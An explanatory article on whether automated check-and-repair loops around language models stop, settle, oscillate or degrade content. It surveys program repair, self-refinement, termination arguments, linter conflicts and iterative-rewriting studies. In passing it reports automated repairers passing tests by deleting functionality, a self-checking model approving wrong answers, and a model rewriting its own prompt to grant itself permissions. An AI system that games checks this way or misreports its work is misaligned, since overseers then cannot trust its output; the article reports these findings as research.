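# Do automated check-and-repair loops converge, oscillate or degrade content?

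## What is a check-and-repair loop, and what can happen to it?

A check-and-repair loop is an automated process that checks a piece of content, changes it in response to the findings, and checks it again. The content can be a program, a summary, a cloud configuration or a research paper. Developers build such loops around large language models because a model's first attempt often breaks some requirement, and a compiler, a list of rules or another model call can find the error before a person has to look.

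Every loop has four parts: the content, a checker, a repairer and a stopping rule. The checker judges the content and reports violations, a violation being one requirement that the content fails. The repairer, usually a language model, changes the content in response to that report. The stopping rule ends the process. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, define the software version in nearly these terms: a system generates, validates and repairs until it has a correct solution or reaches a preset limit. In outline:

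```
content  ← first draft                        # round 0
findings ← check(content)
round    ← 0
while findings is not empty and round < cap:
    content  ← repair(content, findings)
    findings ← check(content)
    round    ← round + 1
return content, findings
```

A round is one repair followed by one check, and the cap is the maximum number of rounds. Caps are meant to prevent endless cycles, but Kiecker and colleagues found that developers rarely justify the number they pick. Other stopping rules depend on progress. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a loop that stops and calls in a person when the number of violations has not fallen for three rounds in a row. The outline returns the findings with the content so that whoever receives it can tell whether the content passed or the loop ran out of rounds.

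### History

Search-based program repair came first. In 2009 Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues described the method later called GenProg in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. It starts with a faulty C program, one test that exposes the fault and a few tests (two to six in their trials) that the program already passes. It keeps 40 variants of the program, randomly deletes, swaps or inserts statements using code already in the program, and runs the tests on each variant. The search stops when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations. It found repairs for all ten trial programs, which totaled 63,000 lines, and a successful run took about three minutes on average. Some repairs removed functionality. The patch for a code formatter ended an infinite loop by dropping the handling of C-style comments, which no test covered. When the researchers withheld the test for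 POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server, the search closed a web server's security hole by disabling those requests.

Language models let the repairer read the findings instead of mutating code blindly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model critique and revise its own answers, repeatedly if needed, to produce training data. Two papers from early 2023 turned this idea into general-purpose loops. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model to write the draft, the feedback and the revision, for at most four rounds, with all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. Over seven tasks, this beat the same models' one-pass output by about 20 percentage points on average, although the gain in mathematics was 0.2 points at best. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work between an actor that attempts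 the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a further model call that writes a short note on what went wrong. The actor then tries again with up to three of these notes in memory. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, this raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 91 per cent.

### What the checker rests on

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), an overview of reasoning models across the sciences, separates loops that feed an error from the execution environment back to the model from loops in which the system critiques its own output. For judging how far to trust a pass, a finer sorting helps:

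- Execution: the checker runs the content and observes the result. A test suite is the usual example.
- Fixed rules: the checker compares the content with written rules and does not run it. Checkov, the static analyser that Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, put in their loop, reads a cloud configuration and passes or fails it on individually numbered security checks.
- Another model: a separate model grades the content. In some of their experiments Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, used a process reward model, which is a model whose training taught it to score steps of reasoning.
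- The same model: the model that wrote the content also judges it, as in Self-Refine.

Rules and most tests return the same verdict each time they check the same content, but a model may not. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* therefore keeps its optional review by several models outside the loop, because repairs cannot settle if the standard keeps changing. Models also vary widely in how well they check. On school mathematics problems, the process reward model accepted valid answers about 80 percentage points more often than invalid ones. For a Llama model in the same role, the difference was 3 points, so its verdicts were close to chance.

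Self-checking looks weakest where errors are hard to see. When Madaan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for feedback on its own mathematics, it replied that everything looked good for 94 per cent of the problems. Only about 75 per cent of its first answers were right, so it must have approved wrong answers to at least 19 per cent of the problems. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues of work up to 2024, found no reliable evidence that prompted models could correct themselves using their own feedback, except on a few unusually well-suited tasks. Results were good when the models had reliable external feedback. The survey also classes part of the Reflexion work as unrealistic, because its question-answering loop used the correct answers to decide whether to try again. These findings concern models that are now several generations old, and the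 rates will have changed.

Running code does not guarantee a correct verdict either. For programming tasks, Reflexion runs tests that the model itself writes. On the MBPP benchmark, 16.3 per cent of the Python solutions that passed these tests were wrong, against 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues say this is why their loop scored lower on MBPP than GPT-4 did in a single attempt (77.1 against 80.1 per cent).

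### Stopping, settling and improving

People who ask whether a loop "converges" may be asking whether it stops, whether the content stops changing, or whether the content gets better. The answers can differ for the same loop.

A cap on the number of rounds is enough to make a loop stop, but whether the content settles depends on the repairer. Content is at a fixed point when the repairer returns it unchanged, which can happen while violations remain. A loop can also stop the first time the content passes the check, even if the repairer would have changed it again in another round.

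A loop usually has no access to the facts that determine whether its content has improved. Wu and colleagues, in their work on stopping, therefore distinguish how many of a checker's votes accept a version from whether that version is valid. A checker can pass faulty content (false acceptance) or fail sound content (false rejection), and a false rejection triggers an unnecessary repair. With a small Qwen model on school mathematics, five compulsory rounds raised the share of valid answers from 74.0 to 87.5 per cent under favourable conditions. Under a deliberately mismatched prompt, the same five rounds cut it from 70.0 to 11.6 per cent. With that prompt, repairs spoiled a correct answer at some point in 55 per cent of the problems, and the checker's majority vote accepted 24 per cent of those damaging repairs. Self-Refine and Reflexion, run for a fixed number of rounds in the same conditions,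 ended with 8.0 and 9.5 per cent valid answers. The setting is artificial, so these figures are little guide to how often real loops collapse, but they show that a loop can stop with far fewer valid answers than it started with.

Six outcomes need names. Some describe how a loop ends and others the path it took, so one run can show several.

- Accepted and sound. The content passes and deserves to. *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (2026) describes a pipeline in which models write an ontology, a formal map of concepts and their relations, and a parser and a logical reasoner check it. Its most common successful run passed the first check and never reached the repairer.
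- Accepted but faulty. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, ran a loop in which AI agents wrote and tested an economics paper. One of the paper's propositions was false as written, because of a flaw in Chen's own specification, and the test agents whose job was to attack the paper missed it.
- Fixed point with violations left. The repairer has nothing more to offer and the checker keeps reporting the same thing. Shinn and colleagues guarded against a close relative of this with a simple rule: if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response more than three times, end the attempt.
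- Oscillation. The content returns to an earlier version, or a requirement alternates between passing and failing. In 28.5 per cent of the runs that Agyekum and Santos studied, at least one security check flipped and then flipped back.
- Drift. Meaning or quality changes gradually in a way that no single round asked for. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrote its own prompt. In the condition concerned with happiness it never converged in three runs, and the prompt grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 over twenty levels, mostly by adding permissions to itself to have positive internal states.
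- Cap reached. The ontology pipeline had a cap of 1,000 cycles. Some runs patched a minor syntax error after anything from 1 to 50 cycles, while others failed on the same error over and over until a person aborted them.

### A loop that alternates

Suppose a summary must stay under 50 words and mention five facts about a bridge closure: the date, the duration, the cost, the bus diversion and access on foot. The first draft reads:

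> The council will close the Harbour Bridge to all motor traffic from 3 March. Engineers expect the work to last eleven weeks. The repairs will cost £2.4 million, which the county will pay. Buses will run by way of Mill Road until the bridge reopens. People on foot can still cross during the day.

The first draft has all five facts but is 54 words long, so the checker reports one violation, the length. In round 1 the repairer deletes the last sentence, which cuts the text to 45 words, and the checker reports that access on foot is missing. In round 2 the repairer puts the sentence back, which restores the first draft word for word. If the repairer always responds to the same report in the same way, the loop will alternate between these two versions for as long as it runs. The reader gets a summary that is too long if the loop is capped at four rounds, and one that omits that the bridge is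 open on foot if it is capped at five.

Both requirements can be met at once. "Harbour Bridge closes to motor traffic on 3 March for eleven weeks. The £2.4 million repair will send buses along Mill Road; people on foot can still cross" has all five facts in 28 words. The loop does not find this version because each report lists only the current violation, and the easiest fix for either violation causes the other. A repairer given the full list of requirements would probably find it. If the limit were 15 words, no repairer could fit in all five facts, and more rounds would only cost money.

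Chen's loop had the same problem on a larger scale. Its 25 tests included a 100-word limit on the abstract, a half-page limit on the literature review, and checks for missing citations and clarity. The first four or five rounds removed the serious errors. For about 25 rounds after round 11, between one and four tests failed at a time, but which ones failed kept changing because the tests would, in Chen's words, "fight each other". In round 35, one test failed because of a figure's formatting. In round 36, two different tests failed because a proof was too long for the main text and the introduction did not make a key point visible enough to a skimming reader. Chen stopped there and corrected the rest by hand.

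### Measuring a trajectory

A per-round score measures the version that exists after each round. A cumulative-best score reports the best result up to that round, so it can never fall. In Agyekum and Santos's data, the average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2 per cent at round 0 to 83.4 at round 4, then fell to 82.6 at round 5. A cumulative-best score would hide that drop. Part of the drop may be due to which runs were left, because runs leave the loop once they pass, and only 1,029 still had a score at round 5, against 3,151 at round 1.

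The right score depends on which version the pipeline returns. Shinn and colleagues plot the cumulative share of household tasks solved, 130 of 134 after twelve further trials, which is reasonable if solved tasks are not attempted again. Self-Refine returns its last version, so the per-round score is the relevant one. A cumulative-best score describes the output only if the pipeline stores every version and can identify the best one without the answer key.

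Edit distance measures how much the text moves. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, count the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into the next, and divide by the length of the longer version:

Δ(t) = edits from V(t) to V(t+1) ÷ max(length of V(t), length of V(t+1))

A Δ of zero means an exact fixed point. Because models tend to keep adjusting hyphens and commas, the paper also defines an approximate fixed point as two consecutive steps with Δ below 0.02 and a change in word count below 3 per cent. This measures stability, not quality, which a separate model judged. It can also miss slow drift. A text that grows by 2 per cent a round stays around the threshold at every step but is almost half as long again after twenty rounds, so it is worth measuring the distance from round 0 as well.

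Regressions need a third kind of record, kept requirement by requirement. Agyekum and Santos count one whenever a check that passed at one round fails at the next. This presupposes a decision on what counts as a single requirement: if one encryption rule covers two storage buckets and only one of them starts to fail, the rule has both passed and failed. For the bridge summary, with the length limit and the five facts as six requirements and the distance counted in words, the record looks like this:

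| Round | Words | Requirements met | Best so far | Regression | Distance from previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 1 | 45 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | access on foot | 0.17 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | length | 0.17 |
| 3 | 45 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | access on foot | 0.17 |

Both scores are flat, as they would be for a loop stuck at a fixed point. The distance between consecutive versions rules that out because the text keeps changing, but it does not show that the text is alternating between two versions. The regression column shows this. Comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier would also show it, because the distance between them is zero.

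## Under what conditions must a loop end?

A cap on the number of rounds ends any loop, even if an adversary chooses the drafts to keep it going. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves this for a loop in which one model call drafts and another criticises. The paper dropped a stronger claim, that successive drafts must move closer together.

Showing that a loop will stop because its content passes or no longer changes requires an assumption about the repairer, the checker or the requirements. Most of the arguments below predate language models, and each has at least one premise that language-model loops tend to violate.

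### A repairer that makes no random choices

Suppose the checker and the repairer each always return the same output for the same input. Suppose also that the repairer sees only the current version and the checker's findings on it, and cannot exceed a fixed length. Only finitely many texts fit within that length, so a loop that never passes the check must eventually produce a version it has produced before. From then on, it repeats the same sequence. If the repairer returns that version unchanged, the loop is at a fixed point. Otherwise it is in a cycle, like the two versions of the bridge summary.

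This argument puts almost no useful limit on how long the loop will take, because 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters. It is more useful for detecting when to stop. If the pipeline stores every version and one of them recurs, more rounds cannot help.

Random sampling removes the guarantee. Language models usually choose each word at random from weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how far the choice strays from the most likely word. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for drafting, checking and repair, but raised it to 1.0 for repair under the mismatched prompt. With random sampling, the same text can lead to a different next version each time it recurs, so the loop may return to it several times without being stuck in a cycle. Randomness can also help, because a sampled repairer might produce the 28-word bridge summary that the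 deterministic one never reaches. Including the loop's history in the prompt, as Self-Refine does, also removes the guarantee, because returning to an old draft does not recreate the old input.

### A gate that counts violations

An acceptance gate keeps a repaired version only if it is no worse than the current one on stated measures. A stricter gate accepts a repair only if the number of violations falls. If the first draft has ten violations, a loop with the stricter gate can accept at most ten repairs, no matter how random the repairer is or how much it rewrites.

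A loop must end if its violation count is a whole number that cannot go below zero and every accepted repair lowers it. If the gate also accepts repairs that leave the count unchanged, the bridge summary alternates forever at one violation. A fractional score can fall by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, without end. A checker that gives different verdicts on the same text can also let through a repair that changed nothing.

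The limit also applies only to accepted repairs. If one attempt in ten lowers the count, ten violations can take 100 attempts on average. If no edit the repairer can make lowers it, the loop will retry forever, so rejected attempts still need a cap. A strict gate makes this more likely. Both obvious edits to the bridge summary leave one violation, so the gate would reject them and keep the 54-word draft. The same problem arises in software when a fix must pass through a worse version. For example, changing a function's arguments breaks its callers until the repairer has updated them all.

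### Repairs that create new violations

Many loops have no gate and accept whatever the repairer returns. Suppose each repair removes one violation and introduces m new ones on average. Each new violation needs its own repair, which may introduce more, so every violation in the first draft starts something like a family tree. This is called a branching process, which mathematicians first studied to find out when surnames die out.

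Let T be the expected number of repairs that one violation leads to, including its own. Its own repair counts as one, and each of the m new violations leads to T more:

T = 1 + mT, so T = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

With V violations at the start, the expected total is V ÷ (1 − m), as long as m is below 1. For a draft with ten violations:

| New violations per repair (m) | Expected repairs | Standard deviation |
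|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 276 |

The last column assumes that the number of new violations follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events. When m is close to 1, a small improvement in the repairer saves many rounds, and a cap set at the expected total would stop many runs that would otherwise have finished.

At m = 1, the number of violations stays the same on average. If the number of new violations per repair varies, the loop still ends with probability 1, but a few very long runs make the expected number of repairs infinite. For example, if each repair introduces either zero or two new violations with equal probability, about half the runs that start from ten violations finish within 220 repairs. If each repair introduces exactly one new violation, as in the bridge summary, the loop never ends.

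When m is above 1, a run ends only if early repairs happen to introduce few new violations. If each repair introduces two new violations with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, m is 1.2. The family of one violation dies out with probability q, where q = 0.4 + 0.6q², because the repair either introduces no violations or introduces two whose families must both die out. The smaller solution, q = 2/3, is the probability of dying out. All ten families die out with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. A real list of requirements is finite, so the number of violations cannot grow for ever and would hover at a high level.

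The model optimistically assumes that every repair removes its target. If a repair instead succeeds with probability s and introduces m new violations whether or not it succeeds, the count falls by s − m per round, and the loop needs V ÷ (s − m) rounds on average. With s = 0.5 and m = 0.2, ten violations take about 33 rounds, compared with 12.5 if every repair succeeds. The model also assumes that these rates stay constant and that violations are independent. Both assumptions fit language-model loops poorly, since the violations that survive several rounds tend to be the hard ones and a rewrite of the whole text can break many requirements at once.

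### Requirements that overlap only a little

The branching model takes m as given. Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, showed how to get a guarantee from the way the constraints overlap. They consider N constraints, each of which depends on some of a set of independent random variables. Their crude repair procedure picks any constraint that fails, draws new random values for all of its variables, leaves the other variables unchanged, and repeats until no constraint fails.

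Let p be the largest probability that a constraint fails under random values. Let d be the largest number of other constraints with which any one constraint shares a variable. The theorem's simplest form requires that

e · p · (d + 1) ≤ 1, where e ≈ 2.718

If this condition holds, some assignment satisfies every constraint, and the procedure finds one after at most N ÷ d redraws on average. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) derives this bound from the general theorem. Suppose each constraint involves five yes-or-no variables and fails only if all five have the wrong value. Then p is 1/32, and the condition allows d up to 10. With d at 10, a thousand such constraints need at most 100 redraws on average, whichever failing constraint the procedure picks each time.

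The condition works by limiting how far repairs interfere. A redraw can upset only the constraint under repair and its d neighbours. If each of these fails with probability p, the redraw causes about p(d + 1) new violations, which the condition keeps below 1/e, or 0.37. In the branching model, that would put m well below 1. This is only a heuristic, because a neighbour may already be one wrong value away from failing. Moser and Tardos avoid this problem in their proof by working backwards from each redraw, building a tree of the earlier redraws that could have led to it. They show that a given tree occurs with probability at most the product of its constraints' failure probabilities, and then bound the sum over all trees by comparing them with a branching process.

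A language model edits text that has just failed instead of drawing fresh, independent values, so the cause of the failure can survive the edit. The overlap between requirements is also rarely small in prose. The length limit on the bridge summary shares words with all five facts, so d is 5, and the condition holds only if a random draft breaks each requirement at most 6 per cent of the time. Rules on tone or consistency also apply to every sentence. Unit tests for separate modules come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

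Interference matters just as much when repairs are tiny. In a satisfiability problem, each clause is a constraint that at least one of its variables must meet. Each clause has two variables in 2-SAT and three in 3-SAT. Christos Papadimitriou's random-walk method picks a failing clause and flips one of its variables at random. *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods* notes that the flip always repairs that clause but may break others.

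If a 2-SAT formula has a solution, the current assignment's distance from it is the number of variables whose values differ. At least one of the two variables in a failing clause must differ, so flipping one of the two at random reduces the distance with probability at least 1/2. The distance therefore behaves no worse than a random walk along a line. *Quantum Walks* (2012) derives from this that 2n² flips, for n variables, find a solution at least half the time. In 3-SAT, the guaranteed probability of moving closer is only 1/3, according to *Runtime-coherence trade-offs for hybrid SAT-solvers* (2024), and in the worst case the walk drifts away from the solution.

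Uwe Schöning's remedy was to start again from a new random assignment if 3n flips had not found a solution, where n is the number of variables. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) gives the number of restarts needed for 3-SAT as on the order of (4/3)ⁿ. With 50 variables, the worst case is about 1.8 million restarts for 3-SAT, compared with 5,000 flips for 2-SAT. Random 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 1.6 clauses per variable are much easier.

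All of this assumes that a solution exists. If none does, the search never ends, as *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations* points out for a closely related method. In 2-SAT, if the search has still failed after a large enough multiple of n² flips, the clauses almost certainly cannot all be satisfied. No comparable figure exists for a language model. A model that reads the findings may do far better than a random flip, but if it misreads the cause of a failure, it can move further from a solution with every round.

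### Ruling out candidates

A loop must also end if it has finitely many candidates and never tries a wrong one twice. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) writes programs this way. A generator proposes a program that works on every example collected so far, and a verifier searches for an input on which it fails. If no such input exists, the program is correct and the loop stops. Otherwise, the verifier adds the failing input to the examples, which prevents the generator from proposing the same program again.

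Suppose a shop ships orders of £40 or more for free, and the generator has to find this threshold among the whole numbers from 0 to 100. It proposes 50. The verifier returns a £45 order, which should ship free but would not under that threshold, so every threshold above 45 is ruled out. The generator then proposes 20, and the verifier returns a £30 order, which should not ship free, so every threshold up to 30 is ruled out. Each round removes at least the candidate just proposed, so 101 rounds are always enough. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) gives the same reason why CEGIS terminates on finite problems.

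With infinitely many candidates, the loop may never end. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) finds that always using the smallest counterexample doesn't change which problems CEGIS can solve. Limiting the counterexamples by reference to earlier examples lets CEGIS solve some new problems but stops it from solving others. A finite set of candidates can still take a long time to search, because 30 yes-or-no choices already give more than a billion candidates. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) proves that for a large class of such methods the finite problem is NP-hard, and so at least as hard as 3-SAT.

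The argument that this loop must end depends on the generator using every earlier counterexample, but a language model that sees only the latest failing test may return a program that an earlier test already ruled out. The pipeline can keep all the counterexamples and reject such programs automatically, but it cannot force the model to propose anything new, so this loop too needs a cap on rejected attempts.

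### A constant chance of success

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 rely on probability instead of elimination. They treat the loop as an absorbing Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them and at least one state that the process never leaves. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a language model working with a formal verifier, a tool that proves properties of programs. The work has four stages: write the code, compile it, find conditions that hold on every pass through the program's loops, and have a solver complete the proof. Each attempt clears its stage with probability δ, and after a failure the model retries the same stage. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ is 0.5. If δ is above zero, the process eventually succeeds with probability 1.

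*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a similar theorem, assuming that the verifier makes no mistakes, attempts are fresh and independent, the failure probability ε is below 1, and there is no cap on the number of attempts. A task of n steps then takes n ÷ (1 − ε) model calls on average, which for four steps is the 4/δ result. The theorem does not cover most repair loops, because they start each attempt from the last failure.

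Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials, all of which reached verification. The trials used no language model, only random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes. They therefore confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real loops. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift in practice and leave tests on real models to future work.

The paper's formula also underestimates the probability of long runs. It bounds the probability of needing more than k attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, but with four stages in sequence the true probability has an extra factor that grows roughly as k³. For δ = 0.5 and k = 17, the formula gives at most 0.006 per cent, while the true figure is 0.64 per cent, about a hundred times higher. The paper's simulation agrees with the higher figure, since its 99th percentile is 17 attempts. Anyone who set a timeout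 from the formula would see many more failures than expected.

Measurements do not support a constant δ. In Wu and colleagues' favourable setting, repair corrected 41.5 per cent of wrong answers in the first round and 3.2 per cent in the fifth. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that the share of still-unsolved programming problems solved by each attempt fell roughly exponentially for all three models tested. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) fitted the same kind of curve to results from 17 models, and the fit was very good for 13 of them.

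Whether the loop must still end depends on why the repair rate falls. Each failed attempt may make the next less likely to succeed, perhaps because the model is stuck on a bad approach. If the rate in Wu and colleagues' setting kept shrinking by the same factor every round, about 35 per cent of the wrong answers would never be corrected, however long the loop ran. Wu and colleagues favour another explanation, that easy errors are repaired first. Suppose half of the errors have an 80 per cent chance of repair in every round and the other half a 3 per cent chance. The average rate is then 41.5 per cent in round 1 and about 3.1 per cent in round 5, almost exactly what they measured. Every error would eventually be repaired, but after an average of 17 rounds, compared with 2.4 at a constant rate of 41.5 per cent. Averages per round cannot distinguish the two explanations, but repeated attempts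 at the same problems, some with the failed history in the prompt and some without, could.

The chain also has to stay in the success state once it gets there. That is a reasonable assumption if the checker is reliable and the loop stops as soon as a check passes, but it fails when revision continues after a pass. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), 16 per cent of code-repair runs with three compulsory revisions produced a correct patch and then lost it. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) instead uses a chain with no final state, in which answers move between right and wrong indefinitely. This process never ends by itself, although the share of right answers stabilises.

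A more practical use of these chains is to estimate the probabilities from logs and ask how likely success is within a given budget. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives a formula for this from fitted records of agent runs. In the simplest case, an unfinished run succeeds with probability s at each step and fails for good with probability f, and the chance of success within k steps is

R(k) = s ÷ (s + f) × (1 − (1 − s − f)ᵏ)

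With s = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this gives 69 per cent after five steps and never more than 75 per cent. Both figures depend on s and f staying the same from step to step.

### Conflicting fixes in linters

Ordinary software has had these problems for years. ESLint checks source code against rules on style and likely errors, and can fix many violations automatically. According to its *custom rules* documentation, it runs every rule again after each round of fixes, and repeats this up to ten times or until nothing fixable remains. It then reports any remaining problems.

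ESLint's design allows fixes to introduce new violations. A rule that puts quotation marks around a name may choose single or double marks arbitrarily, because a separate rule will correct the marks in the next pass if they are wrong. If two fixes change the same characters in one pass, ESLint applies only one of them, and users cannot specify which. The documentation therefore advises rule authors to keep fixes as small as possible, which in Moser and Tardos's terms keeps d low.

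None of this guarantees that the passes will end, because users can combine rules from different sources and no overall count has to fall with each fix. ESLint's *Circular fixes detected …* page gives the example of one rule that removes a trailing comma and another that puts it back in the next pass. Without a cap on passes, the two rules would keep undoing each other's changes indefinitely.

Until March 2025, the only sign of such a conflict was that fixable errors remained after ESLint had fixed the file, which puzzled many users. Version 9.23.0 added a warning. ESLint (2025) gave the example of a configuration in which one rule forbids semicolons at the end of a statement and another requires them. No code can satisfy both, so someone has to remove or reconfigure one of the rules. The documentation suggests finding the conflicting pair by applying a single fix by hand and seeing which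 new problem appears.

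## Does text stop changing when a model keeps rewriting it?

A model can also revise its own output without a checker. Someone gives it a draft and an instruction such as "improve this", then feeds each result back with the same instruction. Each rewrite counts as one round. Models told to improve a text usually stop changing it within a few rounds, while models told to reword it tend to alternate between two versions.

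### Abstracts that settle

Wu and colleagues, who introduced the edit-distance measure Δ, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, for ten rounds. They instructed the model to make the prose clearer and more concise without changing the meaning, and to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal. They ran the loop twice on each abstract, once at the default temperature and once at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word.

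For an abstract of 1,500 characters, the limit of 0.02 on Δ for an approximate fixed point amounts to 30 single-character edits.

| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached an approximate fixed point | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average rounds to reach it | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Came back unchanged at least once | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average rounds until that happened | 4.7 | 2.6 |
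| Unchanged in round ten | 28 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Average Δ in round ten | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |

At the default temperature, the average edit shrank along a curve that fits the data closely:

Δ(t) = A·e^(−kt) + c, with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070

Here t is 0 for the first rewrite, and c is the floor that the fitted curve approaches. The measured average can fall below c, as it did in round ten. With k at 0.923, the part above the floor shrinks by 60 per cent every round. For the 1,500-character abstract, that means about 98 character edits in the first round, 45 in the second and 24 in the third, levelling off at about ten. These figures are averages. In round ten, 28 abstracts did not change, and the other 22 changed by the equivalent of about 19 characters each.

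A single unchanged round is weak evidence that a text has settled. Of the 47 abstracts that came back unchanged at the default temperature, 19 changed again in round ten, which random sampling explains. Four abstracts also changed again after an unchanged round at temperature 0. A deterministic model would have kept returning the same text, so temperature 0 evidently does not make GPT-5.5 fully deterministic. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping only after several small edits in a row.

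To test whether the abstracts had improved, another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the temperature-0 runs. It chose the tenth every time. On a five-point scale, average clarity rose from 4.0 to 5.0 and scientific style from 3.5 to 5.0, while technical fidelity stayed at 5.0. This is weak evidence because it covers only ten abstracts and no human judged them, and one language model may be biased toward the prose that another settles on. Oddly, the conciseness scores rose by only 0.3 in the first round, when the edits were largest, but by 0.8 over the next nine rounds, when the edits were much lighter.

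### Java code and endless renaming

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, found much the same pattern in code. They took 230 Java files from a teaching collection and asked GPT-5.1 to refactor each one (reorganise the code without changing what it does) for readability five times in a row. The model saw only the current version each time. The share of lines it left unchanged rose from 45 per cent in the first round to 76 per cent in the second, then 86, 89 and 92.

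Much of the early editing was arguably unnecessary, since the researchers had picked files that already followed good practice. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to 73 and from three methods to six, and lost most of its inline comments. The study did not measure whether people found the rewritten code easier to read.

Peitek and colleagues also ran the loop on copies with meaningless names and on copies without comments, and they conclude that the model moves different starting points toward a common form. Each copy settled, but it is unclear whether they settled on the same form, because the similarity scores, which cover only the lines that differ, give the conclusion weak support. Similarity between the original files and the comment-free copies fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, while similarity in the pairs that involved meaningless names rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87.

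Adding "especially with respect to identifier naming" to the instruction to improve readability stopped the code from settling. In the later rounds, GPT-5.1 was still renaming things on about 20 per cent of the lines, compared with an average of 5 per cent over all rounds under the general prompt. The researchers think the model switches among a few plausible names because it has no record of those it has already tried. The number of lines and methods stayed nearly constant in these runs, so anyone tracking only the size of the code would have thought it had settled.

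The task was to leave the code's behaviour unchanged. The loop ran no tests, but the researchers afterwards ran existing unit tests for 154 of the files. Across all versions, 1,070 of 59,489 tests (1.8 per cent) failed, excluding failures the researchers judged superficial, such as a reworded error message. The pass rate fell by less than 1 per cent per round, and it was already below 100 per cent for the original files, partly because the test set-up broke some tests. The real breakages mostly involved edge cases such as empty input, and a later round occasionally fixed one.

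### Paraphrasing in circles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. Each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, even though a sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases. In one of their longer examples, a paragraph about Australia contains the phrase "fair compensation" in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and "fair pay" in rounds 2, 4 and 6.

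The same paragraph also shows that a text's meaning can drift in one direction while its wording oscillates. In the original, goods from all over the world are made in Australia. In the first paraphrase they are only available there, and none of the next six paraphrases restores the original claim. The original ends by calling Australia the best country in the world, but by round 7 it is only one of the most remarkable places on Earth.

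To measure the alternation, Wang and colleagues average the edit distance d between each version and the one two rounds before, and subtract the result from 1:

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

The score τ measures how similar versions two rounds apart are, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, a small Qwen model 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 0.60. A text that has stopped changing also scores 1, but comparing neighbouring versions would distinguish it from a cycle, and there is some evidence of this kind. Under a prompt that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure, τ fell from 0.80 to 0.67, so versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68.

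The cycle persisted at temperatures up to 1.5, with a random choice among four prompts each round, and when switching among four different models. The researchers also edited 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

### Why the instruction matters

A model told to "improve this" can correctly return the text unchanged once it finds nothing worth improving, and the prompt for the ICML abstracts explicitly allowed this. If the instruction is "say this differently", returning the same text would not follow the instruction, so a model that complies has no fixed point to reach.

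The text seems to return to earlier versions because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The model also produces a few phrasings far more often than others, so when it has to change B, it is likely to produce A. Wang and colleagues tested how easily a model could predict each version from the one that followed it. This was hard at first, but after several rounds the previous version was almost as predictable as the next one. When they showed the model both its current and previous versions and asked for something different from either, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

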